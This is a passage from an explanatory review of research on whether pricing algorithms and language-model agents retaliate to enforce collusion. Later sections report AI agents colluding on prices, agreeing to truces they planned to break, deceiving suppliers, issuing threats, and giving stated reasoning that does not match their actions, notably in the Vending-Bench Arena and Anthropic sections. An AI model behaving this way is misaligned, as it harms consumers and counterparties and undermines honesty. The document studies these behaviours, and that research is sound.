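Suppose both algorithms have settled on a price of 1.78, the most common one among pairs that charged the same price. Each earns about 0.32 per period. If one cuts its price to about 1.60, it can earn about 0.35, or 10 percent more, for one period. In the next period, its rival cuts its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then rise gradually, and in most sessions they return to their old level after five to seven periods.

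On average, the forced cut lowered the deviator's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit is worth 20 times one period's profit, so the deviator's net loss was 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit. More than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

The size of the cut made little difference to the response. If one algorithm lowered its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, its rival still went down to about 1.54 in the next period, and the deviator, now following its own strategy again, went down to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance, they would not first move further away from it. The deviator's second cut also supports their interpretation that this is punishment. Its rival's most recent price was still high when it chose 1.55, so going lower made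 sense only if its table already reflected the coming price war.

None of the algorithms learned grim trigger. They experimented so much that, under grim trigger, an accidental price cut would soon have led both to punish each other permanently. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from all 225 possible situations.

### Ruling out a mistake

If the high prices came only from poor learning, they should also appear where punishment is impossible or cannot work. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases. Algorithms without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned profits only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. Rounding the competitive price up to the next available one already yields a profit gain of about 12 percent. Algorithms with memory but a discount factor of 0.35, which gives little weight to future profits, reached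 a profit gain of 16 percent. The gain rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which theory does not predict. The researchers suspect this happens because the discount factor also affects how fast the algorithms learn.

They also calculated the best reply to each algorithm's final strategy. In the combination they examined most closely, 50.5 percent of sessions ended in Nash equilibrium, with both algorithms playing a best reply on path. Most of the others came close, and across all sessions the algorithms fell short of the best possible payoff by an average of 0.2 percent on path. Very few pairs were in subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires a best reply in all 225 situations.

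The on-path result is stronger evidence than the price war. The sessions in Nash equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85 percent. At such high prices, a cut immediately raises a seller's profit, so keeping the price high can be a best reply only if the rival's later response costs the seller more than the cut would gain. This is enforcement as defined earlier, and for about half the sessions it follows from the calculation, however one interprets the price movements.

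Punishment can also emerge when sellers take turns setting prices. In Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), each Q-learner responded to its rival's current price. When the Q-learners had few prices to choose from, they often reached equilibria in which punishment kept prices high. With more prices, they increasingly settled into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one of them raised its price sharply. These cycles kept average prices above the competitive level but were generally not equilibria. Price wars in these cycles are part of the normal pattern of play and need not be responses to a breach.

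### The same price pattern from a different pair of strategies

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that the price war after a forced cut shows collusion. To construct a counterexample, they reduce the market to a prisoner's dilemma with two prices, one high (collusive) and one low (competitive). Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

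| Last period | Seller 1 now charges | Seller 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the high price | high | high |
| It charged the high price, its rival the low one | high | low |
| It charged the low price, its rival the high one | low | high |
| Both charged the low price | high | high |

Suppose both sellers are charging the high price and the experimenter forces seller 1 to cut. In the next period, both charge the low price, seller 2 because its rival undercut it and seller 1 because it has just charged the low price itself. Both then return to the high price. Seller 1 gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 one period later, so the cut is unprofitable if its discount factor is above 0.27. This sequence has all the features that Calvano and colleagues reported: a cut, a price war, a recovery and a loss for the deviator.

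But the two strategies are not in equilibrium. If seller 2 cuts its price, seller 1 keeps charging the high price. Seller 2 could therefore undercut seller 1 in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

The example proves that one forced price cut cannot establish that a pair is in equilibrium. In the price war, seller 2 does punish seller 1, and the punishment deters seller 1. But seller 1 poses no such threat to seller 2, which an experimenter would discover by forcing seller 2 to cut its price as well.

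One-sided threats are also unlikely to account for most of the original results. The two algorithms are identical before training, so in pairs with a one-sided threat, the algorithm forced to cut its price should be the one that can do so without punishment about half the time. If 40 percent of the pairs had a one-sided threat, about 20 percent of the forced cuts would have been profitable, but fewer than 5 percent were.

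Den Boer and colleagues also object that an average price path can hide sessions in which prices moved quite differently. This is a fair criticism of the averages, but it doesn't apply to the share of price cuts that were unprofitable, because that share counts individual outcomes. It shows that cutting the price was nearly always unprofitable for the deviator, although the price wars that followed may have differed.

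In simulations that Den Boer and colleagues ran with two prices, 41 percent of pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift and 2 percent grim trigger. Another 4 percent always charged the low price, and the remaining 53 percent were not in any equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many high prices came from pairs outside the two collusive equilibria. They conclude that the algorithms do not systematically learn to collude.

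In this comparison, however, a pair counts as being in equilibrium only if both strategies are best replies in every situation, on and off path. Two patient tit-for-tat players would fail that test, as shown earlier, even though each punishes every price cut. The 53 percent may therefore include many pairs that punish, as well as pairs that charge high prices for no good reason.

### Slow learning and better alternatives

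They also object that the collusion arrives far too late to matter for the firms' discounted profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 percent of its total discounted profit. The algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and they choose almost all of their first 165 prices at random.

Some of the delay is unavoidable with this method, because a rival that still chooses most of its prices at random cannot reliably reward restraint or punish a cut. In the version with two prices, den Boer and colleagues calculate that win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the rate of experimentation falls below 29 percent. In their simulations, the rate fell below that level in period 12,308, and almost no pairs played the strategy before then.

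Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their algorithms before using them. But when the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the average profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Each pair had learned its own prices and its own way of returning to them, which algorithms from other pairs had not learned.

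Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm might do better with different software. They tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard learning method that keeps no record of the rival's prices and gradually favors prices that have earned high profits. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each achieved a profit gain of 49 percent, measured from the start of learning. When one seller used Exp3 against a Q-learner, it achieved 62 percent and the Q-learner achieved 26 percent.

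These points weaken the prediction that firms will end up with colluding Q-learners, but they are irrelevant to whether a trained pair punishes price cuts.

### Price wars after price increases

In the standard account of collusion, sellers punish a rival that charges too little. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that pricing algorithms also start price wars when a rival raises its price. This is odd, because a higher price sends customers to the other seller. Punishing the increase also does nothing to deter cheating, because at the prices these algorithms charge, a seller that raises its price alone already loses money.

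The original experiment showed signs of the same behavior. Calvano and colleagues noted that their algorithms punished any move away from the usual prices and responded in much the same way whether one seller or both had moved. This is probably because a Q-table stores the 15 prices as unrelated labels. It doesn't record that 1.85 is higher than 1.78, so an algorithm has to learn its response to each combination of prices separately.

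Epivent and Lambin also found pairs of algorithms that settled on outcomes worse for both than competition and punished departures from them. The folk theorem allows this. In the market described above, a seller whose rival always charges the lowest available price can earn about 0.204 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition. Threats can therefore hold patient sellers to profits between those two figures. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behavior can occur in equilibrium but question how closely it resembles collusion between people.

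Their findings still leave sellers with a reason not to cut prices, because a cut would start a price war even if other changes would too. But the findings make it hard to argue that the algorithms recognize cheating. The algorithms have learned to respond to departures from a familiar pattern, and that pattern can be bad for both of them.

### High prices without any punishment

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed that learners can also cooperate when retaliation is impossible. In the paper's game, two agents each have 2 dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by g and split equally. If g is 1.8, both get 3.60 when both invest and 2 when neither does. If only one invests, it gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Each agent earns more by not investing, whatever the other does, so this is another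 prisoner's dilemma.

The agents are Q-learners without memory, and each has just one estimate for investing and one for not investing. They nevertheless cooperate much of the time, in a recurring cycle:

1. While both invest, each agent's occasional experiments show that not investing pays more, so its estimate for not investing rises.
2. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, one agent stops investing. The other's payoff from investing falls, and it soon stops too.
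3. Neither now earns much, and because both keep choosing the same action, their estimates for it fall quickly.
4. Their estimates for investing have hardly changed, since they rarely try it. These estimates still date mostly from the time when both invested, so both agents start investing again.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents' errors become correlated even though each experiments independently. The cycle disappears if the agents experiment enough or update both estimates at the same speed. For two agents that start with equal estimates, it is possible only if the rate of experimentation is below

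1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which is about 67 percent for g = 1.8 and 18 percent for g = 1.2. Coupling therefore occurs more easily when cooperation is more valuable.

In this cycle, one agent defects, the other follows, and both return to cooperation after a while, which is also what a brief punishment looks like. An experimenter can distinguish the cycle from punishment by first stopping the agents from learning and then forcing one to deviate. Once learning has stopped, an agent without memory cannot respond to the deviation.

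### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply to work of this kind in *Algorithmic collusion*. They distinguish genuine collusion, in which the expectation of retaliation prevents price cuts, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms miss a chance to earn more. They argue that which of the two emerges depends largely on how the algorithms explore.

They compare the gradually fading random exploration that they used in 2020 with optimistic initialization. Under optimistic initialization, an algorithm always picks the price with the highest estimate, but all the estimates start far too high. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another until the estimates roughly match what it earns. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had used this method and found high prices even among algorithms that could not condition on past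 prices or that maximized only current profit.

The new simulations used identical products that cost 1 to make and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Without memory, algorithms with random exploration almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic initialization settled on much higher prices. With one period of memory, optimistically initialized algorithms kept prices high even when the discount factor was close to zero, too low for the threat of future punishment to matter. With the same memory, algorithms with random exploration charged competitive prices when the discount factor was low and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when it was high enough.

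Tests with forced price cuts confirmed the difference. The algorithms with random exploration punished the cuts, but the optimistic algorithms did not, whether they had no memory or a discount factor near zero.

The reply gives good evidence that the 2020 result was not an instance of coupling. It also makes one of the 2020 robustness checks harder to interpret. The researchers had reported that algorithms with very high starting values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly, but the profit gain alone doesn't show whether those algorithms had learned to punish.

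Calvano and colleagues reply to Epivent and Lambin that grim trigger also punishes price increases, so the collusion is still genuine. But they admit they are puzzled that algorithms would learn this by trial and error.

What we can infer from a price war therefore depends on how it began and whether the algorithms were still learning. The table shows what should happen if an experimenter stops the learning, forces one seller to cut its price, and then repeats the test with the other seller.

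| Why prices are high | Response to a forced cut | Is the cut profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers deter cuts | Price war, whichever seller cuts | No |
| Only one seller deters cuts | Price war if its rival cuts | Only for the seller that its rival does not deter |
| Estimates are coupled and there is no memory | None | Yes |
| Both charge high prices regardless | None | Yes |

Evidence from real markets rarely allows such a test. When competing gas stations in Germany both adopted pricing algorithms, their margins rose, but the margins of a station that adopted one alone did not change significantly. This is consistent with collusion, but Calvano and colleagues note that such studies typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the higher prices.

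### Algorithms and people in the same market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared Q-learners with people in a simpler market. Sixty simulated buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. If one cuts its price to 3, it takes the whole market and earns 180. If both then charge the competitive price of 1 for a round, the undercutter earns 30, which is 90 less than if both had stayed at 4. Even one such round would deter a seller with a discount factor of at least 2/3, and the experiment used 0.95.

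Because there were so few prices, Werner could read the strategies directly. The most successful algorithms had learned win-stay, lose-shift. For the experiments with people, Werner selected algorithms that were profitable, hard to exploit, and able to return to cooperation after a deviation. These algorithms no longer learned while playing against people. Of the 313 participants, 218 set prices, and the other 95 made no decisions and received the profits that the algorithms earned. Each participant who set prices played three games, never meeting the same person in more than one, and those who faced an algorithm knew it.

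Markets with two algorithms had higher prices than markets with two people. When one person faced one algorithm, prices were about the same as between two people, but varied widely because people responded to the algorithm in different ways. Markets with three sellers were more competitive when one was an algorithm than when all three were people. Prices could rise above those in all-human markets when most sellers used algorithms, especially if the people were inexperienced.

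Two algorithms kept prices higher with each other than with people, possibly because a punishment deters only partners that notice it and adjust. Q-learners that trained together have had thousands of rounds to do so. The results might differ if the algorithms kept learning while playing against people.

### Faster learning with continuous prices

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) addresses the objection that Q-learning is too slow. It uses the market from the original experiment but replaces the Q-table with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks. One network estimates the value of each price, and another chooses prices. The algorithm can set any price within a range instead of one of 15, and what it learns about one price changes its estimates for nearby prices. It also learns where to experiment more and where less.

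Training took 50,000 periods instead of about a million. If sellers changed prices every hour, training would still take almost six years. The average profit gain across 100 runs was about 30 percent, compared with 85 percent in the original experiment. Individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 percent.

Frick then stopped the learning and forced each algorithm in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests. In those cases, the rival typically punished for one period, and the two then raised their prices together in small steps. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83 percent remained unprofitable when the algorithm repeated them for five periods.

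The 36 percent only indirectly measures how many algorithms learned to punish. The figure was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller has little to gain from cutting a price that is already low, so even a slight response can make the cut unprofitable. In about 20 percent of the runs with profitable cuts, the algorithms did punish the cuts, but too weakly to deter them.

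Frick also reports that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, averaged over 100 periods. Gains this small are about what one would expect without any punishment, so they don't show that punishment almost worked. If both sellers charge about 1.56, which corresponds to a profit gain of 30 percent, the best one-period cut raises profit by roughly 0.9 percent in that period. Averaged over 100 periods, that is 0.009 percent even if the rival never responds.

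In one run that Frick examined in detail, prices gradually returned to their high level after a small cut, but after a large one they settled near the competitive price and stayed there. This is closer to grim trigger than anything in the original experiment, where nearly all pairs eventually recovered from any deviation.

Another neural-network method, proximal policy optimization, achieved profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. It learned to charge high prices whatever its rival did, so the most profitable algorithms in the study were also the ones that did not punish price cuts.

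## Do language-model agents retaliate to enforce cooperation?

Language models are trained on text that includes game theory textbooks, histories of cartels, and stories of betrayal and revenge. An agent built on one can therefore retaliate in its first game, unlike a Q-learning algorithm, which begins training with no information about cartels or price wars. But the agent may be reproducing a familiar pattern from that text rather than responding to the game's payoffs.

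In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available models, in a game where four agents each decided how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it described one of ten rounds. The theory of repeated games predicts such a difference if the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation. But the model nearly always contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, after which nobody could respond to a low contribution. Teo concludes that the model recalls a level of cooperation associated with the type of game and does not work out its move from the current round.

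Language-model agents also adapt differently, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during a game. The agent responds to its partner only because each new prompt contains a record of earlier rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites the long training that Q-learning needs as one reason economists turned to language models. Fixed weights make testing easier, because an experimenter can write any history into the prompt, including a betrayal that never took place, and record the agent's next move.

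Language-model agents can give reasons for their moves, but those reasons may not be the actual causes. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine models in markets with two and three sellers. It measured separately whether a model reported its intentions accurately and whether its stated reasoning matched how it set prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match its pricing. The model whose reasoning matched best also kept prices above the competitive level. When an agent writes that it is punishing a rival, an observer still has to check whether it would have acted differently if the rival had kept cooperating.

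### Response to a forced betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, forced a breach of cooperation and recorded the response. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce in each of ten rounds. To calculate an agent's payoff, subtract the two agents' total output from 15, then multiply the result by that agent's own output. If the game is played only once, the equilibrium is for both to produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each, which is the highest combined payoff.

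Both agents started with an output of 5. One lowered its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. In round 6, the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable deviation when the other produces 3.75. The other agent responded by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other went back to 3.75.

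The agent's response harmed the partner slightly more than was needed to protect its own earnings. The agent would have earned the most against the partner's output of 5.625 by producing about 4.7. By producing 5 instead, it earned 0.1 points less and reduced the partner's earnings by about 1.8 points. But both agents had started at 5, so the agent may simply have returned to its starting output.

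Whether this response would deter a betrayal depends on what the agent requires before it forgives. A partner that deviates while the agent is producing 3.75 gains about 3.5 points. If the agent then produces 5 for one round, the partner can still earn 25, only 3.1 less than by cooperating. The concession in round 7 was a larger loss, lowering the partner's payoff by 6.25. As with tit-for-tat, the threat is much stronger if the deviator has to accept a bad round before cooperation resumes. Yao and colleagues report only one concession, so it is unclear whether the agent would have forgiven a partner that simply returned to 3.75.

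They model the agent's moves with a formula that puts one weight on the partner's payoff and another on equal outputs. After the betrayal, the first weight falls to 0 and the second rises to 1. Each round supplies only one new move from which to estimate both weights, so the formula describes the retaliation more than it explains it.

The result comes from a single illustrated run. Yao and colleagues also place the betrayal and the response in the same round, although the agents are supposed to move simultaneously, so it is unclear when the agent learned of the betrayal. A sample prompt for the study's other game includes an instruction to punish a partner that exploits the agent. The plain prompt for the output game has no such instruction, but if the researchers used a similar one there, the agent was following it when it responded to the betrayal.

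The same game had a known last round. Cooperation declined only near the end, although backward induction predicts that it would fail from the start. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. Gemini Pro thus responded to the last round in a way that the much smaller Qwen model did not.

### Apologies and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what happens after a breach when agents can apologize. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. In the standard version, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and the other received a penalty of 10.

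The prompt gave the agents the outcome of a first round that they had not played. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote a short message and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round, which was the last. The researchers repeated every condition ten times, for 8,640 games in total. In 480 of these, an agent that apologized could also take on some of its partner's penalty as compensation.

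The table shows what happened after one agent defected on a cooperating partner and then apologized. The first two columns of figures come from the games without compensation.

| Model | Defector then cooperates | Victim then cooperates | Defectors that paid compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
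| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini show the clearest signs of retaliation. After mutual defection, both agents nearly always cooperated. After a one-sided defection, the defector also cooperated almost every time, but the victim defected in 34 percent of games with GPT-5.5 and 54 percent with Gemini. Both agents were therefore generally willing to cooperate after a bad round, but often defected after a partner had exploited them.

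This resembles the repaired version of tit-for-tat described earlier, in which the deviator cooperates for one round while its victim defects. In the standard version of the game, a defector avoids 2 penalty points. If it then cooperates and the victim defects 54 percent of the time, its expected penalty in that round rises by 0.54 × 8, or about 4.3 points. That would deter a defector with a discount factor of at least 0.46, if cooperation then resumes. At GPT-5.5's rate of 34 percent, the threshold is about 0.74. These thresholds are rough because the rates combine three versions of the payoffs. The games also ended too early to show whether cooperation resumed.

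Apologies were sometimes associated with less retaliation. When Claude defected and apologized, its victim cooperated in 76 percent of games, compared with 46 percent when Claude did not apologize. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim that apologies caused the difference, because they did not assign them at random. Whatever made a Claude agent more likely to apologize may also have made its partner, another copy of the same model, more likely to cooperate.

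The evidence on compensation is mixed for the same reason. Every compensated game with GPT-5.5 and Gemini ended in mutual cooperation, whereas Gemini's victims often defected after an apology without payment. Gemini paid 5 points on average, which splits a penalty of 10 equally between the two agents. But with Claude, mutual cooperation followed 9 of 16 apologies without payment and only 3 of 14 with payment. Mistral always paid, but its victim cooperated only once in 30 games.

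Defections are harder to interpret in one version of the payoffs, where mutual cooperation gave each agent a penalty of 5. Two agents that took turns exploiting each other would also average a penalty of 5, so an agent that defected after being exploited could have been trying to take turns. Claude cooperated much less often after apologizing in this version than in the others. In one exchange, a Claude agent said it defected to balance out the previous round.

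The reasons agents chose did not reliably predict their next moves. Many chose "repair trust" after defecting on a cooperator. When the agents also had information about an earlier round, games where this happened ended in mutual cooperation about 74 percent of the time with Claude and 23 percent with Mistral. Nearly half of Mistral's ended in mutual defection. Some messages contained explicit threats. In one Gemini game, the victim of a defection warned that it would have to start defecting if its partner kept defecting, and both then cooperated, though a single exchange is not enough to establish that the threat was the cause.

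### Punishing the wrong agents

In a two-player game, an agent can punish only its one opponent. Teo also let agents punish individual members of a group. Each token in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, so an agent lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed. After seeing the contributions, an agent could anonymously pay 1 token to take 3 from any other member. In experiments with people, this option raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens.

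Among Qwen agents, punishment slightly lowered contributions at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish generous members more. For each additional token a member contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 with the 7-billion model and 0.41 with the 14-billion model. Two other models showed almost no relationship between contribution and punishment. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors more, by 0.25 for each token they held back.

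Assuming these figures count punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, we can estimate the agents' incentives. With the largest model, an agent that contributed one more token would have given up 0.6 tokens but avoided losing an average of 0.75 to punishment. Punishment would have made contributing worthwhile, yet contributions did not rise. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed one more token would have lost 0.6 tokens directly and about 1.9 more through punishment. The small models thus mostly punished in ways that discouraged contributing, while the largest may have punished well enough to encourage it but failed to respond to the incentive.

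People who punish generous members are sometimes taking revenge for earlier punishment. Teo tested for this by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next, and found almost no correlation at any size. But the prompt for the punishment decision listed only the current contributions, and the agents never learned who had punished them, so the experiment could not have detected a grudge against a particular agent. The agents may also have ignored history partly because the prompt left out earlier rounds.

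The agents' choice of whom to punish is harder to dismiss, because they could see who had contributed what. But the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, and the software counted any answer it could not parse as a decision not to punish. Teo considers the finding preliminary. The models tested were also far weaker than the four commercial ones in the apology experiment.

### Matching prices without a threat

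Two of Anthropic's experiments show how easily identical agents can appear to be enforcing cooperation. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers with the same costs each tried to maximize their own profit. With a private channel, one seller warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by round 3 the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

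Price matching can deter price cuts, because a seller that lowers its price gains no customers and earns less on each sale if rivals match every cut before customers respond. But the sellers may also have charged the same price because they ran on similar models and saw the same information. Anthropic presents the result as an example of such conformity, alongside a software project in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. Forcing one seller to cut its price would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic reports no such test and does not give the number of games.

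In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. If all the agents first defect in the same round, none of them can be responding to another's defection, even though this would look like mutual punishment in a log.

### Do agents fear price wars?

In an earlier pricing experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had designed for Q-learners and told them to maximize long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw recent prices and notes it had written to itself. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents soon charged more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish and her colleagues searched the notes for an explanation and found concern about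 price wars, which they identified as one mechanism behind the high prices. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording also affected how much the agents colluded.

A seller that tries to avoid a price war has a reason not to undercut its rivals. The same reason may also keep it from retaliating when a rival undercuts it, which makes a price war less likely. Testing whether sellers would retaliate therefore requires observing what they do after a rival cuts its price.

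Lee's own experiment used a similar prompt in a market with four sellers and tested inexpensive models from the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximize joint profit was 2.05. Some markets had four copies of one model, and others had a mix of models. Each of the eleven combinations ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

The profit gain, measured as in the Q-learning experiments, averaged 79 percent in the Claude markets, 72 percent in the Gemini markets and 24 percent in the DeepSeek markets. It was below zero in the GPT markets, mostly because prices rose so high that customers stopped buying.

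Lee then recorded what a seller did after a rival first went at least a cent below its price.

| Model | Cut its own price next, periods 2–30 | Cut its own price next, periods 31–200 | Notes that mention a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 53% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 4% |

The two models that kept profits highest rarely responded to an undercut once prices had settled. But each undercutter had three rivals, so the chance that at least one responded was higher. If each rival independently cut its price after a fifth of undercuts, at least one would do so about half the time.

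Gemini and Claude usually kept their prices unchanged when a rival undercut them, even though punishing the cut would have raised their profit immediately. If all four sellers charge 2.05 and one drops to 2.00, its profit rises by about 12 percent, while each of the others loses about 4 percent. A rival that matches the cut recovers more than it lost, at least for that period, and takes back part of the undercutter's gain. Gemini's and Claude's restraint benefited their rivals. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini tended to set the highest price, and the others charged a few cents less.

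The notes don't support a simple link between fear of price wars and collusion either. Claude colluded most and rarely mentioned price wars, while DeepSeek mentioned them in more than half of its notes and colluded much less. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was in them at the time. Lee treats the notes as descriptions of behavior, not as evidence of its causes.

In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, all four sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and soon settled there, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents wrongly described this as a stable equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much. Prices stayed high because the agents did not know how demand depended on price and none of them experimented enough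 to find out, not because of any threat.

Lee observed only price cuts that the agents chose to make. Some were only a cent or two, which a seller might reasonably ignore. A large cut could have provoked a stronger response.

### Broken truces between vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents much more freedom to bargain, threaten and deceive. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same busy street in San Francisco for a simulated year. They could email one another under human names and complain to a "management" that never intervened. Each knew its competitors were AI models, but not which ones.

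The business magazine Inc. Russia describes how the first cartel broke down. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

Sol broke the agreement first by charging a cent below the agreed minimum, and Opus responded by cutting its price to the same level. The table sorts these and other reported acts by what came before them.

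| Act | What came before | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Sol cuts its price to $2.14 | Agreement on a minimum of $2.15 | First breach |
| Opus cuts its price to $2.14 | Sol's cut | Reply to undercutting |
| Sol asks management to penalize Opus | Opus's reply | Attempt to have a reply punished as a breach |
| Opus agrees to minimum prices while planning to undercut them | No reported breach | Truce offered in order to be broken |
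| Opus threatens a price war unless rivals charge the retail prices it wants | No reported breach | Threat in support of its own terms |

Opus retaliated and took away Sol's advantage, but the retaliation was too weak to enforce the agreement. Suppose that all customers buy the cheapest drink and that sellers with equal prices share them equally. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns about 21.7 cents per customer in the market. If Sol alone charges $2.14 for a day, it earns 64 cents. Once everyone charges $2.14, each earns 21.3 cents. Sol therefore gains about 42 cents per customer on the first day and loses a third of a cent each day after that, so the losses would take more than four months to cancel the gain. To deter Sol, Opus would have had to match the cut much faster or go well below $2.14.

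Opus's later conduct is harder to interpret as enforcement. Inc. Russia reports that Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs. It tried to divide the market by type of product, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable goods. It also became a wholesaler and offered competitors discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted. This offer resembles enforcement because it threatens harm to any seller that departs from a set price, but Opus set the terms itself, and a competitor that refused them had broken no agreement.

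TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol two and Kimi one. These totals do not separate truces broken to gain an advantage from those abandoned to punish a partner that had already cheated. The evidence that Opus planned some breaches in advance is more informative than its total. Opus also noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar arrangements.

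The researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the runs were individual observations more than a firm comparison between models. The behavior also varied between model versions. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four more arena games with newer models. All three models deceived their suppliers, but none colluded, so they had no price agreements to break or enforce.

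## How do observers mistake enforcement for hostility?

To tell punishment from hostility, an observer must infer what the agent would have done if its partner had behaved differently, usually from an incomplete record. Most of the errors below occur because the record is missing something or because a score ignores part of what was recorded.

### Records that start after the provocation

If B defects once on a tit-for-tat player and the log begins in the next round, the tit-for-tat player at first appears to an observer to be exploiting a cooperative partner. Including the previous round would correct this impression. But a grim trigger player may be punishing a defection from many rounds before the log begins, as may be the case in the three-round log discussed earlier.

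In *A Naive Psychological Analysis of Counteraggression*, Carpenter and Darley (1978) showed observers a videotaped fight. Some saw only the fight, while others also saw the earlier aggression that the person who started it was responding to. Both groups recognized the opening move as aggressive, but those who saw only the fight considered it morally illegitimate, while those who knew about the provocation found it acceptable. Carpenter and Darley suggest that the earlier scenes shifted responsibility for the fight onto the person who had provoked it.

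The history changed whether observers thought the act was justified, but they called it aggressive either way. An evaluator who asks only whether an act is aggressive could get the same answer with or without the history, and would not notice that anything was missing.

Even observers who know about the provocation may think less of an agent that retaliates. *Perception of an Aggressor and His Victim* reports two experiments in which 320 college students read a short passage describing a simple act of aggression. They rated a victim who retaliated less favorably on every dimension than one who did not. The passage described a single incident, so the students had little reason to credit the retaliation with preventing future attacks. In a repeated game, however, never retaliating encourages further exploitation.

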